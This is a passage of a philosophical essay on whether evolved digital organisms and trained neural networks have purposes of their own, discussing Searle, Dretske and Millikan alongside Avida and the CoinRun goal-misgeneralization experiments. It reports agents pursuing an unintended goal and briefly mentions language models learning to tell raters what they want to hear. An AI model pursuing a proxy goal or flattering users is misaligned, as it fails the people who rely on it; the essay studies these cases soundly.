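Searle accepts that a stricter definition along these lines could probably exclude the wall, but his main point is that somebody would still have to interpret the machine's states as computational. We can discover patterns of events in nature, he says, but calling them computation adds an interpretation, just as calling a natural object a chair does. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books he put this more mildly, saying only that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether something is "intrinsically"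 a digital computer.

### What selection needs

Searle seems to be right that part of our description of Avida depends on a choice of labels. Consider a circuit that outputs a high voltage when its two inputs are at the same voltage, and a low voltage otherwise. If we call the high voltage 1 and the low voltage 0, the circuit performs EQU. Nothing in the circuit determines which labels we should use, and if we swap them, it outputs 0 when its inputs agree and 1 when they differ, which is XOR.

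But swapping the labels doesn't change how the circuit behaves or what happens as a result. In Avida, some patterns of voltages cause similar patterns to form elsewhere in the memory, and they do this more often if they respond to their inputs in a certain way. The patterns will spread at the same rate whether we call that response EQU or XOR. Selection requires patterns that get copied and differ in their effects. Searle says he isn't limiting the patterns we could discover in nature, so he seems to allow everything that selection requires.

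He could ask what makes two patterns copies of the same program, if not our interpretation. His own discussion of carburettors suggests an answer. He says that they can be made of brass or steel because we define them by their physical effects, while we define computers by assigning zeros and ones. But we could also define the programs in Avida by their physical effects, so that two stored patterns are of the same type if the rest of the machine responds to them in the same way. Someone who still objects to the word "program" can say that the stored pattern is for producing a certain output.

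Searle also argues that programs explain nothing beyond what the physics of the machine already explains. He admits that we often say "the machine did that because it is running this program and not that one". He compares this with saying that a novel begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. Such explanations work because they refer indirectly to what an author or programmer intended.

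That may be right about a word processor, but nobody wrote the EQU sequences that evolved in Avida. The researchers wrote Avida and its 26 instructions, so their intentions explain why each instruction has its effect, but not why the instructions came to be in this order. An explanation of the order has to include the fact that earlier sequences got more processor time because they performed EQU.

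Searle might answer that we choose to describe the machine as performing EQU because we find that description useful. Other descriptions of the same events would indeed explain less. The experiments ran on a cluster of 64 processors, and a list of all the voltages in one of them wouldn't explain why EQU sequences spread in 23 populations. But as White argued against Searle, the fact that an explanation depends on how we describe something doesn't make what it explains observer-relative.

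### Simulation or instance

Perhaps Avida only simulates evolution, in which case its programs might have only simulated functions. Searle points out that simulating a hurricane on a computer doesn't make the program an explanation of the hurricane, and nobody expects the simulation to cause wind damage. But Pennock told Discover (2005) that Avida "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it", because its programs really replicate, mutate and compete.

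Whether a simulation of something is also an instance of it seems to depend on what is being simulated. Searle remarks that he is writing his article on a word processor, which simulates an old-fashioned typewriter. It has no ribbon or metal type, but he really does write with it. Avida is more like the word processor than the model hurricane if evolution requires only copying, variation and competition, as Dennett says, but not if it requires proteins and DNA. The International Society for Artificial Life adds, in its *introduction to digital evolution*, that we don't call evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals just because it works on different material.

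In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, Pennock (2007) states his view more carefully. He argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of the thing it simulates and leaves out another, and that practical considerations determine which properties are relevant. Whether something counts as a simulation or an instance can therefore depend on the context. Avida is a simulation of the evolution of living things in one sense and an instance of evolution in another.

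Although this makes the border depend on our interests, it doesn't support Searle, because our interests determine only which question we ask. Avida contains no DNA, but it does contain things that spread because of their effects, and the historical accounts of function depend only on the latter.

Some critics doubt that digital organisms can teach us much about real ones. The Nature Institute's *Digital Evolution?* objects that it is "vacuous" to talk only of variation, inheritance and selection, because everything depends on how real organisms vary, what they inherit and how selection affects them. The philosopher Philippe Huneman argues that the causes a simulation isolates are always mixed with many others in nature, so such simulations can offer only candidate explanations of what happens there.

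Both objections may be right without affecting the question about functions. Even if we can't learn anything about tapeworms from Ray's hyper-parasites, one of their routines could still have spread because it took over parasites' processors. Similarly, we can explain why an EQU sequence evolved in Avida without the details that Avida leaves out, although those details matter for explaining how hearts evolved.

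The objections have more force against the claim that digital organisms are alive. According to The New Atlantis, Pennock finds it increasingly hard to doubt that they are. Ray was willing to call anything alive if it copied itself and could keep evolving without a fixed limit, but he didn't expect general agreement. On the organizational account and on Jonas's, a living thing must also maintain itself. Something can have a historical function without being alive in that sense.

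### The four questions

In Avida, the researchers chose which operations to reward, but selection among the programs produced the sequence that performs EQU. Hyper-parasitism evolved in Tierra without anyone choosing it.

If everyone disappeared during a run, the programs would go on copying themselves until the power failed. On the historical accounts, they could evolve new functions that nobody would know about, and these would be intrinsic purposes in the weaker sense. Searle would say that only electrical currents were left, since nobody would be there to treat them as programs.

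An EQU sequence fails when it can't do what helped earlier copies spread. The experimenter may have a different standard. When Ofria's programs stopped copying themselves in the test, they were doing what had helped their ancestors survive, but for him the experiment had gone wrong.

A program that loses EQU will probably leave fewer descendants, but it is hard to identify anything that the loss would harm. The program takes in no materials and repairs nothing. The computer's memory preserves it, although in Tierra random errors eventually destroy any program that the reaper doesn't. A program can lie idle without harm, like a torpedo in a storeroom. If researchers stop a run on Friday and restart it on Monday, every program resumes at the instruction where it stopped.

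## The trained network: whether learning escapes Searle's charge

Avida's programs evolved their abilities over generations, whereas an artificial neural network can acquire abilities during its own existence, through training, without anyone having to write down how they work. If a purpose can come from learning, a trained network might have purposes that its makers didn't give it.

### What people choose and what training does

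Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate training with an imaginary program called SmartCredit. It gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 simple units, called neurons. Each neuron does a calculation on the numbers it receives and passes the result to the neurons in the next layer. Each of the about 150,000 connections has a weight that determines how much the number passing along it counts.

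The programmers choose the network's layout, the examples and the error measure. For SmartCredit, they use millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored. An automatic procedure compares the network's output with the assessor's score and makes small changes to the weights to reduce the difference. Nobody chooses the final weights. With different examples, the same network could have been trained to guess people's favourite films.

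A single neuron is enough to show one of these changes. Suppose a neuron decides whether a character in a video game should move right. It has a coin input, which is 1 if a coin lies to the right, and an end input, which is 1 if the end of the level lies to the right. Otherwise, each input is 0. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score, and the character moves right if the score is above 0.5.

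The weights start at 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the end. In the first example both lie to the right, so the score is 0.4 and the character does not move. The score should have been 1, so the error is 0.6. A standard procedure, gradient descent, changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the square of the error. Here it adds 2 × *r* × error × input to each weight, where *r* is a step size the programmer chooses. If *r* is 0.1, each weight goes up by 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.12.

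| | Coin weight | End weight | Score when both lie to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| After one update | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| After two updates | 0.292 | 0.492 | 0.784 |
| After many updates | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the coin is always at the end of the level, the two inputs are always the same, so the two weights rise together. If the coin is then moved behind the character, the coin input is 0 and the end input is 1, so the score is 0.6 and the character runs away from the coin. The programmer may have wanted a coin-finder, but she never decided how much the end of the level should count. If she adds some examples in which the coin is on the left and the correct score is 0, the coin weight will move towards 1 and the end weight towards 0.

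### Dretske on learned meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could give a state a meaning for the system it belongs to, and not just for us. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes two kinds of cause. When a room cools and the heater comes on, the cold is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why cold turns on a heater instead of ringing a bell. A thermostat's structuring cause is the work of the people who designed and wired it.

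An electrician connects the metal strip to the heater because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. But this fact makes a difference only because the electrician knows it. Dretske was looking for cases in which what a state indicates helps to explain behaviour without depending on anybody else's knowledge.

He found them in animals that learn. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and is sick. After that it leaves monarchs alone. Dretske's argument, applied to the jay, goes roughly like this:

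1. Some state of the jay's brain occurs when there is a monarch in front of it, so the state indicates monarchs.
2. Because eating a monarch made the jay sick, learning connected this state to turning away.
3. So the state now makes the jay turn away because of what it indicates. If it had indicated beetles, it wouldn't have got this job.
4. So the state has the function of indicating monarchs, and no designer or user gave it that function.

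If the jay later turns away from a harmless butterfly with similar wings, it makes a mistake by a standard that comes from its own past. Dretske didn't think an inborn reflex was enough. Like Sober, he held that natural selection explains why a population is full of animals with the reflex, but not why this particular animal has it.

Does training a network meet these conditions? There is good evidence that states inside trained networks indicate things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of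 the time.

A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers can check this by altering the activity that seems to stand for a square and seeing whether the model's moves change accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such experiments show that language models' internal states affect their output.

Dretske's most important condition is that the state got its job because of what it indicates. The single neuron seems to meet it. Its coin weight went up because the coin input was 1 when moving right was correct, and no engineer had to notice this first. The Othello model's states are a better example, because nobody told the model there was a board. The jay could presumably see butterflies before it learned to avoid them, whereas training builds the network's indicators while giving them their jobs. This difference doesn't look like a serious obstacle, because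 a state that tracks the board only slightly will reduce the error slightly, and training will then strengthen it.

Engineers arranged the training for their own ends, but that doesn't settle what develops during training, just as it didn't with Avida's rewards. A police handler also arranges a sniffer dog's training, and the smell of explosives still comes to mean something to the dog.

The dog also shows what a trained network may lack. The handler wants to find explosives, but the dog wants a biscuit, and the biscuit works as a reward because of something about the dog. Dretske explained desire in this way. To be thirsty, for instance, is partly to be in a state in which getting water strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. In a network, a formula that people chose does the strengthening, and they usually switch it off before they put the network to use. So training seems to satisfy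 Dretske's conditions for meaning better than his conditions for wanting.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The neuron that ran away from the coin is a simplified version of a real case. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun to test how well trained agents (programs that choose actions) cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle in between kills the character.

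Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play this game from the picture on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies the right answers. The network tries actions, and the training procedure makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The coin was worth 10 points, and during training it always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it to random places the character could reach, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

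A character that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so showing that the agent wasn't looking for it takes some care. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would have hit the coin if the coin had been invisible. The real agent hit it slightly more often, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

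If the agent wasn't after the coin, it had at least two other possible goals, moving right or reaching the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by making a wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The same network also contains evidence for the other answer, which complicates this apparent solution to Scheffler's problem of multiple goals. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is on the way. During training, the critic's estimates guide the changes to the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Yet the actor goes straight through the wall. So there may be no single answer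 to what the whole agent was trying to reach.

In another of their experiments, the designers' intentions don't settle the matter either. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the red line was in its way, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. The training had left open whether colour or shape mattered. A designer who had never thought about red lines would have had no intention for the agent to follow or violate, yet the agent had a definite preference in the thin, behavioural sense.

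### Fault or success?

When the agent runs past the coin, we could say that it has failed to do what we trained it for, or that it has succeeded at something else. It doesn't seem right to call this a bug. A bug is usually a mistake in the instructions, such as a plus sign where the programmer meant a minus, and she can fix it by changing that line. In CoinRun, the researchers used the reward they intended, and the training procedure worked as it should. The agent's tendency to go right is spread over its weights, and no line of code contains it.

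The CoinRun agent's failure also differs from a mistake in choosing the reward, because the agent does badly by a rule that was correct. If Avida's researchers had accidentally assigned the largest reward to the wrong operation, the programs would still have done well by the rule as written.

If anything was wrong, it was the choice of levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The training method matters too. In the 2023 experiment, one agent kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

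To call the run a success, we need to say what the agent was aiming at, and Langosco and colleagues offer a test for whether it was aiming at anything. They compare two explanations of a path, τ:

- *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is the probability of the path if something was pursuing a goal. It averages over many possible goals, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible beforehand.
- *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) is the probability of the path if a mere device was following some fixed rule. It averages over many possible rules in the same way.

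If the reward is low but *p*<sub>agt</sub> is larger on average, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tried this in a small grid of squares. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program was an agent when it went reliably to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 when it had memorized one route and got lost after starting somewhere else.

The test captures a real difference between going to the wrong place and blundering about. But somebody has to decide beforehand how plausible each goal and each rule is, and Langosco and colleagues admit that this is generally hard. They also write in their definition that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward, which recalls the cyberneticians' phrase "may be interpreted". At best, the test establishes that the agent has a goal in the sense that a torpedo does, not that reaching the right-hand side is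 what the agent is *for*.

On a historical account like Millikan's, the function of the agent's tendency to go right is to get coins. Training never rewarded going right in itself, and strengthened the tendency only because it led to coins. In the same way, the signal in Millikan's frog concerns food and not black specks. When the agent runs past a coin, it therefore fails by a standard that comes from its own training, which happens to be the researchers' standard too.

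Dretske's theory may imply something different about the agent's internal states. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Dretske held in 1981 that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period. Throughout the CoinRun agent's training, any state that carried information that the coin was ahead also carried information that the end of the level was ahead. If one of these states represents the end of the level, it isn't mistaken when the coin moves, because the end is still where it was. The agent would then have failed at its job without misrepresenting anything.

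Langosco and colleagues compare their agent to human beings. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. This comparison is the best reason for saying that the agent succeeded by its own standard. A couple who decide not to have children haven't malfunctioned, even if natural selection produced their wish for each other's company because such wishes helped people reproduce. But we judge the couple by their own standard because we already know that they want something, whereas it is disputed whether the agent wants anything.

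### What language models mean

The CoinRun agent has little in it that we might call a thought. Language models are a harder case, because they produce sentences about almost anything, including their own supposed wants. Their training usually has two stages. Pre-training adjusts the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of existing text. In fine-tuning, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

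Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories of what makes a state represent something. They conclude that language models meet the conditions these theories set, including that a process of selection must have shaped the states. However, they argue that having beliefs and desires about the world takes more than representing it. A model would also need stable dispositions to act, so that the best explanation of what it writes is that it is promoting some goal. They found the behaviour of models in games suggestive, but thought the evidence available in 2024 didn't settle the matter.

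Cappelen and Dever ask what a system's outputs mean and set aside whether a computer could be conscious. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her credit, and she can't learn this from a diagram of the network. Cappelen and Dever give an externalist answer, which appeals to facts outside the network, such as how it came to be the way it is. They argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that we need to adapt them before applying them to machines.

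On this approach, "550" can get its meaning from something other than the designers' intentions. But SmartCredit was trained to agree with human assessors, and if a network gets its standard of correctness from their scores, its meaning looks borrowed, even though nobody wrote its rules. The Othello model seems more independent in this respect because nobody supplied the states that track the board, although people did supply the moves.

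Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that language models can mean something by their words, and they put particular weight on fine-tuning with human feedback. Pre-training rewards a model for continuing a text in a likely way, whether or not the text is true. If raters prefer accurate answers, fine-tuning rewards it for being right about the world. But raters can only reward answers that seem accurate to them, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention the worry that such models learn to tell people what they want to hear. Truth and approval could coincide in training and diverge later, like the coin and the end of the level.

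Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doesn't find it plausible that language models are sources of mental intentionality. During pre-training, he points out, a model has only the distribution of words in text to go on. But he thinks its words can still get their meaning from a language that already exists, unlike a sentence about Nero that an ant happens to trace in the sand. He applies Millikan's theory of language and Gareth Evans's account of names. On Evans's account, a model can use a name that other people have established, but it can't be one of those who keep the name attached to its bearer.

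If Grindrod is right, a model that prints "j'ai grand soif" has produced a meaningful French sentence about being very thirsty, but it doesn't follow that anything is thirsty. The same goes for a model that prints "I want to go on running". We would need other evidence of this desire, such as a steady tendency to choose whatever kept it running across many situations where it had never read about such a choice. Even that would establish a desire only if a desire consists of such tendencies.

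### Searle's review of 2014

In October 2014, The New York Review of Books published Searle's *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of books by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi. Bostrom had warned that machines much more intelligent than people might turn against us. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's reply that such machines would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle added that a malicious motive would be worth worrying about only if it were real, and that it couldn't be real without consciousness.

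Hibbard objects that the danger lies in how a machine behaves, whether or not it is conscious. This is a fair point about danger. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Searle as accepting that somebody could program robots to kill every human in sight. But he denied that computers could set out to destroy us because of desires of their own. Even if he was right, a machine's behaviour might be just as dangerous.

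Searle argued partly from the view that computation is observer-relative. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes his example that he really does add 2 and 2, while his pocket calculator does so only under our interpretation. The reply that worked for Avida also works here, since training changes a machine's physical states according to their effects. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, one contributor complains that Searle argues from the difference between a person and a spell-checking program. That difference doesn't show that no computer could have a motive.

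Old spell-checkers were also programs that somebody wrote. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that somebody had to understand Chinese to write the Chinese room's rulebook, but that the finished rulebook answers questions its author never considered. In a trained network, nobody wrote the rulebook at all. Choi defines knowing a subject as being able to give an unlimited range of correct answers from a mechanism of fixed size, and argues that correct rules are enough for meaning wherever we can specify what counts as correct. But he leaves the origin of intentionality for another work, and a system could know arithmetic in his sense without wanting anything.

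Training weakens one version of Searle's charge, that a machine's purpose is whatever its designers had in mind. The CoinRun researchers intended their agent to get coins, but it learned to run to the right. In the yellow line case, the researchers hadn't chosen between colour and shape as the goal, and the agent's behaviour determined which it was. On the historical account, even when an agent's function matches what its designers intended, it has that function because of what training rewarded. If the researchers had secretly hoped that the agent would learn to avoid coins, its function would still have been to get them. Searle can still appeal to his general theory that every function depends on a value that somebody assigns, but his argument then rests on that theory, and the fact that people built the machine adds nothing to it.

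Training by itself does little to weaken the other version of the charge, that nothing matters to the machine. The network's reward is hard to equate with pleasure. The CoinRun agent took in only the picture on the screen, and the 10 points went into the procedure that changed its weights. Reaching the coin ended the level, so the agent never had time to enjoy having it. After training there were no more points, and the agent still ran to the right.

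This doesn't prove that nothing could matter to any trained network. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one view of harm, we harm something by frustrating its desires. If having desires only requires representing the world and having stable dispositions to act, a network could have them without being conscious, and things could then go badly for it. Searle would say that these were as-if desires. Jonas would ask what the network needed. Choosing between these three positions requires deciding what it takes for something to matter, which experiments with coins can't settle.

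In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi objected that Searle's choice between relative and absolute features omits relational ones. Whether a substance is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, and not on anyone's opinion, since sand is never food. Searle's published answer doesn't discuss the example, but he could say that digestion is a causal process and so intrinsic to nature. What is good for a machine might also be a relation that holds whatever anyone thinks. But the CoinRun agent doesn't live on coins, whereas grass is food for a cow because the cow lives on it.

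### The four questions

The researchers chose the coin as the reward and decided where to put it. Training on the levels they had chosen produced a tendency to run to the right, which none of them had asked for.

If everyone disappeared while the game was running, the agent would keep playing the same way until the power failed. On a historical account, its purpose would still be to get coins, because nothing could change what its training had rewarded.

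When the agent runs past the coin, it fails by both the researchers' standard and the standard of its training. It does what it has a tendency to do, but so does a torpedo whose swings keep growing. A language model that gives a false but pleasing answer is harder to judge, since it may have failed its users while doing what its raters rewarded.

The character on the screen dies when it hits an obstacle, but the network that controls it is unharmed and plays the next level with the same weights.
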